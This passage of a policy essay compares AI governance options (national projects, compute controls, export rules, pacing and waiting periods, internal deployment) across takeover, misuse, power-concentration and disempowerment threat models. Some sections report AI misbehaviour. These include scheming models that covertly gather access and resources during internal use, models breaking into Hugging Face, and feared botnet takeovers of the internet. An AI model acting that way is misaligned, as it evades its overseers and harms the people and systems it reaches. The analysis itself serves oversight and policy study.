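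Members would also have to replace the arrangement within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This avoids deciding in advance how to govern a transformed world, but it postpones the most important negotiation until the United States has the most power to ignore the result.

Forethought's note still tentatively calls an international project the best feasible option. Its author has since become more hesitant, because he now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for giving anyone a monopoly. If progress is slow enough for rivals to catch up and for companies to fix their models, the extra time a monopoly provides is less useful, but its power is just as dangerous.

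### A state that owns its AI

The risk of gradual disempowerment depends partly on who receives the income from AI. Kulveit and colleagues compared a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil. A national project would be even closer to the oil state because the government would own the source of its revenue.

Ownership could also change the government's attitude to automation. Imagine a worker who earns $60,000 a year and pays $15,000 of it in tax. An employer replaces the worker with AI that costs $30,000, of which $20,000 is profit for the developer. If the government taxes that profit at 20%, it receives $4,000 and loses $11,000 overall. With a 50% stake instead, it receives $10,000 and loses $5,000. If it owns the whole project, it receives $20,000 and gains $5,000 each time somebody loses a job. (The example leaves out tax on the money the employer saves, which would make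 automation pay for the government sooner.)

Supporters of public ownership can answer that the money would belong to the public, and that a democratic government could pay it out to everyone, whereas private owners would keep most of it. This is an advantage while voters can still remove the government, but once they can't, they would have little means of defending the payments. People would be better protected if they individually held shares that let them vote against the project's managers than if they received a yearly payment from the treasury, although a sufficiently powerful government could cancel the shares too.

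A single project might delay gradual disempowerment. If it charged monopoly prices or kept its best models to itself, employers would replace fewer workers. A government that wanted to slow automation would also have only one supplier to instruct, but slowing automation would reduce the government's own income. I expect governments to do this mainly where voters, unions and courts are already strong. Elsewhere, a national project is more likely to speed up disempowerment than to slow it.

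## Should computing power be concentrated or spread?

A government can influence an AI project it doesn't own through the chips the project needs. It can narrow control of chips by licensing large purchases or blocking exports, or spread access by paying for universities and small companies to use them. Narrowing control helps against AI takeover if it limits the total compute that goes into AI research, and it helps against misuse for a while. It makes a power grab at home easier, though it may prevent one by a foreign government. If the threat is gradual disempowerment, who owns the chips matters more than how many people can use them.

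### Why governments can control chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for governing AI through compute. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a trained model, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Training a frontier model often takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Officials can also count chips and calculate their performance. A few firms dominate chip design, manufacturing and the lithography machines that print the circuits, so a government with power over one of those firms can affect buyers worldwide.

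The main policies use these properties differently. A reporting threshold doesn't change who has the chips, but it requires a developer to tell the government when it trains a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, often 10²⁶. A licence lets officials decide who may buy or use a large cluster of chips, and an export control lets them do the same for foreign buyers and users. A public compute programme buys or rents chips and gives time on them to people who couldn't otherwise afford it.

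Ownership of chips is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's compute, though both use many of their chips outside their AI laboratories. Google, for example, rents some to cloud customers. The five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. A rule that covered only those five would miss most of the chips, which their owners could rent to a new developer.

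### The same switch can stop a danger or a rival

If officials learn that a company is about to train a model that could escape its control, they could stop the training by cutting off the company's chips, without having to understand the model. Sastry and colleagues discuss hardware that would let an authority do this remotely. But a president could use the same hardware to stop a company that supplies the opposition or competes with a favoured developer, and making the hardware more reliable would also make it more effective for that purpose.

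A dominant firm needs no legal power to exclude others. Google rents out chips and also builds frontier models, so it could give its own researchers priority and tell competitors that it had no capacity left. During a shortage, outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was true.

Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of their own proposals, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. They suggest five guardrails:

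1. Leave small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing alone.
2. Develop and use ways of monitoring that protect privacy.
3. Control compute only where a risk is serious enough to justify acting in advance.
4. Review from time to time which technologies need controls.
5. Give every control both substantive and procedural safeguards.

The fifth does most to prevent a power grab, because a shutdown order is harder to use against a rival if a court can overrule it. It is also the vaguest, and a government planning a coup would ignore it if nobody could enforce it. The first protects ordinary users, but only as long as small clusters cannot produce anything dangerous.

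Some designs give officials less discretion. One idea in the same paper is to physically limit how many chips a buyer can connect, so the chips could run models but not train the largest ones. Nobody would need to hold a switch, although somebody would still decide who could buy chips without the limit. Another idea is to require several parties to approve a risky training run. This makes a reckless project easier to stop, but it lets any one party block a competitor.

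### Narrowing control

Someone who fears a fast takeoff wants to know how much automated research depends on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which researchers, human or AI, produce ideas and chips run the experiments that test them:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour grows tenfold and compute stays the same, progress speeds up only about 3.5 times. If compute for experiments halves, progress falls by 27%. Automated researchers also run on chips, so in a fully automated laboratory a chip shortage would reduce both labour and compute for experiments, and halving both would halve the rate of progress. On this model, limiting compute slows a takeoff even if nobody can limit the supply of ideas.

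If a government takes chips from small developers and the leader doubles its research compute by buying them, the same formula implies that the leader's progress speeds up by 37%. Fewer groups could then start a loop of self-improvement, but the group most likely to start one would get there sooner. Concentrating compute therefore clearly helps against takeover only if there is also a limit on how much the remaining holders can use for research.

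Under the misuse threat model, chip controls mainly constrain the people who train models. An attacker who downloads a finished model needs only enough chips to run it, so a rule that exempts small-scale computing won't stop them. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a specialised model might be dangerous after very little training. Concentrating control of chips is mildly good under this threat model because it reduces the number of developers who might publish or lose a dangerous model, but it does nothing about models that are already public.

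Someone who fears a power grab at home should usually oppose licensing computing power. Licensing lets an official choose who may compete with the leading developers, and it gives the few who keep their chips the exclusive access that Forethought lists as a risk factor for a coup. A narrow rule that set the same limit for everyone, including the government's own projects, would do much less harm and might even help.

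### Subsidising access

Public compute could offset that concentration if it were large enough. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that quarterly rate, giving outsiders a tenth as much compute as Anthropic buys would cost about $4 billion a year. A smaller programme could let universities examine models for hidden loyalties and build tools to monitor them, but it would not create a rival to the leading companies.

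Whether public compute helps or harms therefore depends on its size. A small programme for safety research and auditing helps against both takeover and power concentration. A programme large enough to support a new frontier developer does more to spread power, but it adds a competitor to a race that someone worried about takeover wants to slow down. Misuse is a smaller concern in either case, because applicants must identify themselves and the operator can stop a suspicious job. This makes public compute easier to supervise than open weights.

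A government that hands out computing time can also withhold it from its critics. Universities and independent institutes would be safer from this if they owned the machines or if an independent body awarded the time.

### Who earns the income from compute?

When AI replaces a worker, part of the lost wage goes to the owner of the chips. An hour on an Nvidia B300, a leading AI chip, cost $7.19 in late November 2026, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ignoring other costs, an employer who pays a worker $40 an hour saves money by switching to AI only if the AI can do an hour of that work in fewer than about 5.6 chip-hours. If scarcity doubled the price of compute, that limit would fall to about 2.8 chip-hours and more people would keep their jobs. Chip owners would also earn twice as much from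 every hour they rented out.

Compute is scarce. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than supply. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much work. If the work done per chip-hour kept rising at that rate, it would offset a doubling in the price of a chip-hour in a little over a year. Scarcity can delay the replacement of people by AI, but probably not for long unless it keeps getting worse.

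Concentrating control of chips has mixed effects under gradual disempowerment. It gives workers some extra time but sends more income to a small group of owners, who can spend it on lobbying and further automation. Subsidised access, by contrast, makes AI cheaper for whoever receives it, and a small firm with free computing time may use it to replace its staff.

Neither policy replaces lost wages, since a household with free computing time on a public cluster earns nothing from the chips. Individually held shares in data centres or a national project would bring in some income. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment should therefore prefer spreading ownership to spreading access, and should judge a compute policy partly by who receives the income from the chips.

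### Export controls on China

Dario Amodei opposes banning open models, but in the same statement on Anthropic's website he argues for keeping chips from China. China can make only limited numbers of advanced chips itself. He argues that because more compute yields predictably better models, China cannot build more powerful ones than the United States without American chips. Controls on open weights wouldn't affect a model that the Chinese state trained in secret, but a shortage of chips would. He adds that the shortage would indirectly reduce misuse by making it harder to train models that American law can't reach.

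American policy moved in both directions during 2026. In January, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government began reviewing applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Chinese companies could also get compute abroad, for example by renting chips in a foreign data centre instead of importing them. Quartz (2026) describes a dispute over whether firms with operations in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without the required licences.

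A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this last route. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, wrote that the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

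"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of that size would need about a year for a training run of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years for one of 10²⁶. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so a customer can't get around the limit just by splitting a large run between linked sites.

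A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times reported from unnamed sources that Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but might now delay it until 2027, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. These are forecasts by companies with a reason to complain, but they suggest that access to American chips and models still matters a great deal to Chinese developers.

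The forecasts allow a rough estimate of the effect on misuse. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's latest open model was 64 days behind the closed frontier when it was released. If every major release started that far behind, the lag grew until the next one, and no other open developer did better, doubling the time between releases from six months to twelve would raise the average lag from about five months to eight. That would give defenders three more months to repair software, but the extra time would change little in biology.

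### Objections to the controls

China may respond to the controls by racing harder, as it might to an American national project, and by spending more on its own chip supply chain. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of compute controls. If China succeeded, the United States would lose its commercial advantage and its ability to use chips to enforce a later safety agreement. For someone who fears takeover, the controls are therefore worth having only if the United States uses its lead to slow down, or offers to relax them in return for an agreement.

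Evasion weakens the controls but does not flip their sign. Amodei himself describes smuggling as rampant and says that distillation lets China partly evade chip bans, bringing its models to within a few months of American ones. Each new rule closes one route, which gives Chinese companies more reason to use another or to economise on computing power. Z.ai, which released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size.

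Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls work only at the right chokepoints, because a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them. Chip controls act before publication by affecting whether a developer can train the model. But if the danger is somebody running a model that anyone can already download, chip controls impose the costs of a trade restriction and prevent almost no attacks.

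The controls flip sign most clearly between two versions of the power-concentration model. Someone who mainly fears a permanent Chinese advantage should support them, but someone who mainly fears an American president or company has a reason to oppose them, because they delay the strongest open models, which are Chinese and which no American company can withdraw. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, subject to reporting. The official reason for the licences is the risk that chips will end up in China, but the exemption also favours American firms, since a Malaysian company may have to wait for Washington's permission to buy chips that an American competitor in the same city can buy without it.

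If the threat is gradual disempowerment, the controls may do little more than move compute around. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of a B300 had fallen 7% in less than a month. If the two are connected, the controls made it slightly cheaper to automate work outside China.

### When better algorithms replace chips

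In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, weakened one of the premises of compute control. He wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had usually overestimated the figure.

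A threshold of 10²⁶ therefore misses models it was meant to catch. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden other companies.

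Any fixed number will become outdated, though nobody knows how quickly. Epoch AI estimates that reaching a given level of ability takes about six times less training compute each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of three times, but finds 16 to 60 times for the most efficient models that match an existing level of ability. The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. Its last column shows how long training would take on 760 H100s, roughly the limit in the November rule.

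| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Training time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 14 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2 weeks |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 1 day |

A developer would need to know the better methods and have the chips, and the highest rate may not last. But even at a rate of six times a year, a cluster too small for the November rule could reproduce one of today's frontier models in a few months by the end of 2028. To keep such a model from spreading, a government would have to supervise smaller and smaller clusters, which would break the first of Sastry and colleagues' guardrails. Under the misuse model, controlling compute brings less benefit over time and requires more surveillance, so someone who fears power concentration will object more strongly each year.

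Secret projects also become easier. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls Kaplan's figures bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such plan would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. A commenter replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, since the figures cover only "most" Claude models and the strongest ones could have used more than 10²⁶. Another commenter concluded that a pause could still work, but not for as long.

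Chips still matter. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and in Tadepalli's model, better algorithms come from experiments that need chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many improvements help more as training runs get larger. In his invented example, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run four times as efficient. A developer with few chips would gain little from learning that design, so algorithmic progress can widen the leader's advantage even as it lets everyone reach older abilities with less compute.

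For someone who fears a fast takeoff, a company's total research compute is a better target than a single training run, which may be small. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into work that makes AI more capable and work that doesn't, and publish the totals after an independent audit. The government could then cap the first kind without limiting the compute that serves customers. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives a reason to leave customers out of the cap: outside access spreads power and information about what the models can do. Sorting the jobs is difficult because companies would have an incentive to describe capability research as safety work or product development.

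## Is it safer to build and deploy AI quickly or slowly?

People who argue about whether AI should go faster or slower often confuse three speeds: how fast the best models improve, how soon the public gets a model that its developer already uses, and how fast the economy adopts AI. A cap on research compute that exempts customers, for example, would slow the improvement of AI without slowing its use. Faster improvement does harm under all four threat models, though not equally. Faster release makes a power grab harder but misuse easier. Faster adoption hastens gradual disempowerment, but people who hold the normal-technology view mostly want adoption to speed up.

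### Three speeds

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January. Its researchers start using it the same day, the public gets it in April, and a typical hospital adopts it four years later. The speed of improvement is how soon a better model replaces this one. The speed of release is how soon the public gets it after the researchers do, and the speed of adoption is how soon organizations like the hospital start using it. These speeds can move in opposite directions. If a company stops selling its best model and uses the freed chips for research, it speeds up improvement but slows release and adoption.

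The table gives the likely effect of speeding up each one.

| What speeds up | Fast takeoff | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement of the best models | Harmful | Harmful where defences take years | Harmful if the leader speeds up most | Mildly harmful |
| Public release | Mildly helpful | Harmful for dangerous abilities | Helpful | Mildly harmful |
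| Adoption | Unclear | Helpful if defenders adopt first | Helpful among the public, harmful in armies and ministries | Harmful |

Faster AI improvement is worst for someone who fears a fast takeoff, because researchers have fewer months to understand each model before it helps build the next. If the threat is misuse, faster improvement also gives defenders better tools sooner, which may offset the added harm in hacking but not in biology. Kulveit and colleagues think even slow, steady progress could disempower people, so slower improvement would postpone that outcome without preventing it. Early release also has a small effect on disempowerment, since employers can start replacing staff a few months sooner.

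It is hard to say whether faster adoption raises or lowers the risk of an AI takeover. AI that already runs factories and power stations needs people less, and in the bad ending of *AI 2027* it turns on them once it reaches that point. But slow adoption wouldn't stop a takeoff inside one company, and wide use of weaker systems exposes their faults while the damage is still small. The effect on the risk of a power grab depends on who adopts AI. A newspaper or an opposition party with good AI is harder to deceive, but an army that replaces its soldiers with AI loses people who could refuse an order.

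### Models that only insiders use

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to keep more of their best models to themselves, and some models might never be released. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to the company in-house than on sale. The company furthest ahead gains the most, because its model helps to build a better one.

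The primer describes two dangers. In the first, a company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, to automate AI research or even safety research. The model could use that work to gather access and resources without anyone noticing. In the second, the model might do as it is told, but the company could gain so much economic and political power that it disrupts democratic institutions before outsiders notice.

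Both dangers grow as research speeds up, because a delay of the same length then covers more progress. If AI made research four times as fast, a company that used to release its models after three months would have to do so within about three weeks to keep the gap in ability the same. Quick release would therefore do a good deal to prevent a power grab. It would also let outside researchers look for faults the company had missed, which is the reason for the "mildly helpful" rating under fast takeoff.

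Misuse is the main argument for waiting, but Stix and colleagues deliberately leave most of it out of their analysis. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by late November 2026, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. If the employees are right, immediate release would arm attackers. But if the companies withhold the models and keep using them for research, the gap between insiders and everyone else widens. Governments can also widen it, as when officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). The delay protected the public from misuse by customers but left the model just as useful to its developer.

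On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group, according to VandeHei and Allen. Because the models were still internal, cryptographers could start work before criminals could use the same models to find the attack. But outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic chose to announce it, and a company planning a power grab would have kept quiet.

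Stix and colleagues recommend ways to reduce the insiders' advantage without giving everyone the model. Companies would test a model for scheming before employees used it, and set rules on who may use it and for what. A board and a dedicated team would oversee internal use. Companies would also report the model's abilities and safeguards to cleared staff and relevant government agencies, and plan with governments for emergencies. Information about a model is much less dangerous to share than the model itself. But if the reports went only to agencies under the president, he would know more than anyone who might need to resist him. Someone who fears a coup should want legislators to receive the reports too.

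Governments may already have some of the legal powers they need to regulate the internal use of AI. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed American and European legal texts on AI and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover internal use. They also looked at the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which limit access and use inside an organisation as well as sale.

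### The July letter

The pacing proposals of 2026 deal mainly with the speed of improvement. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories.

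The letter asks for a way to slow AI development, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people could sign, including those who doubt that a slowdown is needed now. By a tally he quotes, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, complained that it understated the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of disaster, officials would close it immediately, and the engineers would look bad if they began their statement with its benefits for commuters. He also thought security measures would be futile once AI was improving itself in earnest.

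The signatories turned to the government because no laboratory can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage, a problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If one company waits 60 days while its rivals carry on, it alone loses ground, and the world becomes hardly any safer because the rivals keep advancing the frontier. If all the companies wait, each keeps its position.

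### Amodei's two essays

By September some lab leaders wanted to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed a few days later.

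In 2023, Amodei saw little point in slowing down, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. He changed his mind because AI had begun to drastically speed up AI development that summer and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, agents as misaligned as those models but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend it on alignment.

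He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. At the White House on 29 September, the laboratories signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, but by the end of November there was no new law.

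*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training, internal use or release. It would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could make the wait substantially longer.

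Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. It had also recently delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding.

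### How much time would a wait buy?

A waiting period doesn't stop research, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose the old model multiplies the speed of research by m and the new one by M. During a wait of w days, researchers make progress that would have taken only w × m/M days with the new model. So the delay from one wait is

w × (1 − m/M)

If the old model triples the speed of research and the new one quadruples it, waiting 60 days to use the new one sets research back 15 days. If the new one multiplies the speed by six, the same wait sets research back 30 days. Waiting therefore slows progress most when each model is much better than the last, which is when someone who fears a fast takeoff most wants a delay. The delays also add up over successive models.

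*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both estimate the total with the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. ASI means artificial superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
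| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The results agree partly because they come from the same model, and Lifland stresses that his are medians of wide distributions. Still, the estimated delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock's figures imply that a year's delay would require a wait of about six months for every new model, assuming the delay grows in proportion to the wait. Delaying pre-training achieves even less. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

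The rule could also be easy to avoid. Lifland assumes, generously, that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, but Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could split a large improvement into several small ones and never have to wait.

The effect on power concentration depends on what the company does with the model during the waiting period. The wait restricts research use but leaves the company free to sell the model, so customers could get it before the company's own AI researchers did. Stix and colleagues worry about the opposite order. But a foreign laboratory that bought access could use the model for its own research immediately. A company that feared this might keep the model private until the wait was over, and the public would then get it later than it does now.

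### Who gains from a slowdown?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many small companies adapting models for businesses cannot. He is right that fixed costs are harder on small companies. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company that spends $40 billion a year on compute would barely notice, but a start-up would lose a fifth of a $100 million budget. Exempting developers far from the frontier would avoid most of this problem. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards.

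Other parts of the plan don't fit the accusation well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. A company writing rules to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. The waiting period also burdens the leader most. Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company that was catching up would never have to wait. Someone who fears domination by one company could reasonably support the waiting period and oppose expensive audits, even though both are in the same plan.

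President Trump objects that tighter rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*. China called the companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Gould and Bostock's four-month delay is longer than the best Chinese open model's lag on Raschka's index. Even if private models make the real American lead longer, the lead isn't long enough for several delays of this size. Amodei accepts the concern about authoritarian states and wants to keep the lead through export controls while American companies slow down.

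Pacing also gives whoever enforces it the power to stop a rival, just as control over chips does. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", presumably with June's order against his own company in mind. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. If the aim is to limit such judgements, requiring companies to wait a fixed number of days is safer than setting a threshold that officials have to interpret, because officials only have to judge whether a model is much better than the last, not how dangerous it is. Letting an agency extend the wait would give it more discretion, so under the power-concentration threat model, any extension should apply equally to every company.

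### Slowing down or stopping

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei's September essay amounted to slowing to about 50 km/h, but after the 14-day offer he wrote that he should have said 85. He thinks the driver has to stop in either case.

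Whether slowing down makes AI safer depends on whether researchers can use the extra time to learn how to make it safe. Amodei believes they can, because current models can now teach them a great deal. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If a country stopped for longer than its lead, a takeover could still happen, but another country's AI might carry it out.

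For this reason, Lifland wants a pause as the start of a negotiation. The United States would stop AI research and development as soon as possible to buy some time and show China it was serious. It would then try very hard to get an international agreement. If China proved determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

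Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that companies can build AI safely. He also considers the harm of delay, since he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who thinks takeover is unlikely should give that harm a lot of weight. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, a pause that removed even a tenth of it would lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. If the catastrophe were extinction, that reduction would outweigh most medical progress. The negotiation also matters more than the pause itself. If it fails, the United States has given up part of its lead for little, which is a serious loss to anyone who mainly fears Chinese domination.

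### Is Anthropic racing?

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, released on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, accuses the company of causing the race it warns about. It says Anthropic is trying to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite warning that such AI might escape people's control or leave power in a few hands. It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

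The signatories would not agree on how fast to develop AI. They include Soares and the founders of PauseAI, who want development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting to accelerate it. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, has long promoted open models, which Soares's side tends to fear. But the statement names both loss of control and concentrated power as threats, and a company that races ahead in private while asking for regulation looks bad under either threat model.

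Amodei's November essay explains the strategy that the statement criticizes, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In this strategy, a company shows that safer practices are possible, and market pressure makes its rivals copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

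Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which does more harm than good if even the best company's safety is inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei admits in a footnote. The strategy helps if rivals would have moved nearly as fast without Anthropic, but does harm if Anthropic's lead is a large part of what drives them. Anthropic's voluntary wait is some evidence that it will make sacrifices to set an example, but this one is small, an estimated delay of two to four weeks.

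### Slowing adoption

None of these proposals would do much for someone who fears gradual disempowerment, because a company could pass every safety test and still sell a model that replaces a country's workforce. Kulveit and colleagues expect adoption to be quick once AI is good enough. A firm can copy a trained model for the cost of the computing power, but each human expert needs years of training. Employing people also involves taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. And when people expect a machine to take over a job, they stop learning to do it, so human skills can decline before the machine is ready.

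They propose starting with measurement. They would have statisticians track AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much of what people read and watch is human work. They also suggest using the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether people can still follow what their government does.

To limit AI's influence, governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's freedom to own assets or trade in markets, and tax income from AI to support people and subsidise their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. If only some countries adopt the limits, the strongest economies could be the ones whose people have the least power.

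They also want to strengthen people's influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at the speed of the systems they deal with. AI whose output people can understand would help them keep track of law and science. But a direct democracy could be more exposed to AI that manipulates public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a convincing picture of a society that relies on very capable AI and still leaves people with real influence.

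Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption of AI to be slow, so they want governments to help it along, for example by training workers. If they are right, a rule that keeps a human in every important decision does little harm where the human is useful anyway. Where the human adds nothing, the rule delays benefits to prevent a collapse of human influence that was not going to happen. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that such a collapse could happen, the delay is part of the rule's benefit because it helps preserve human influence.

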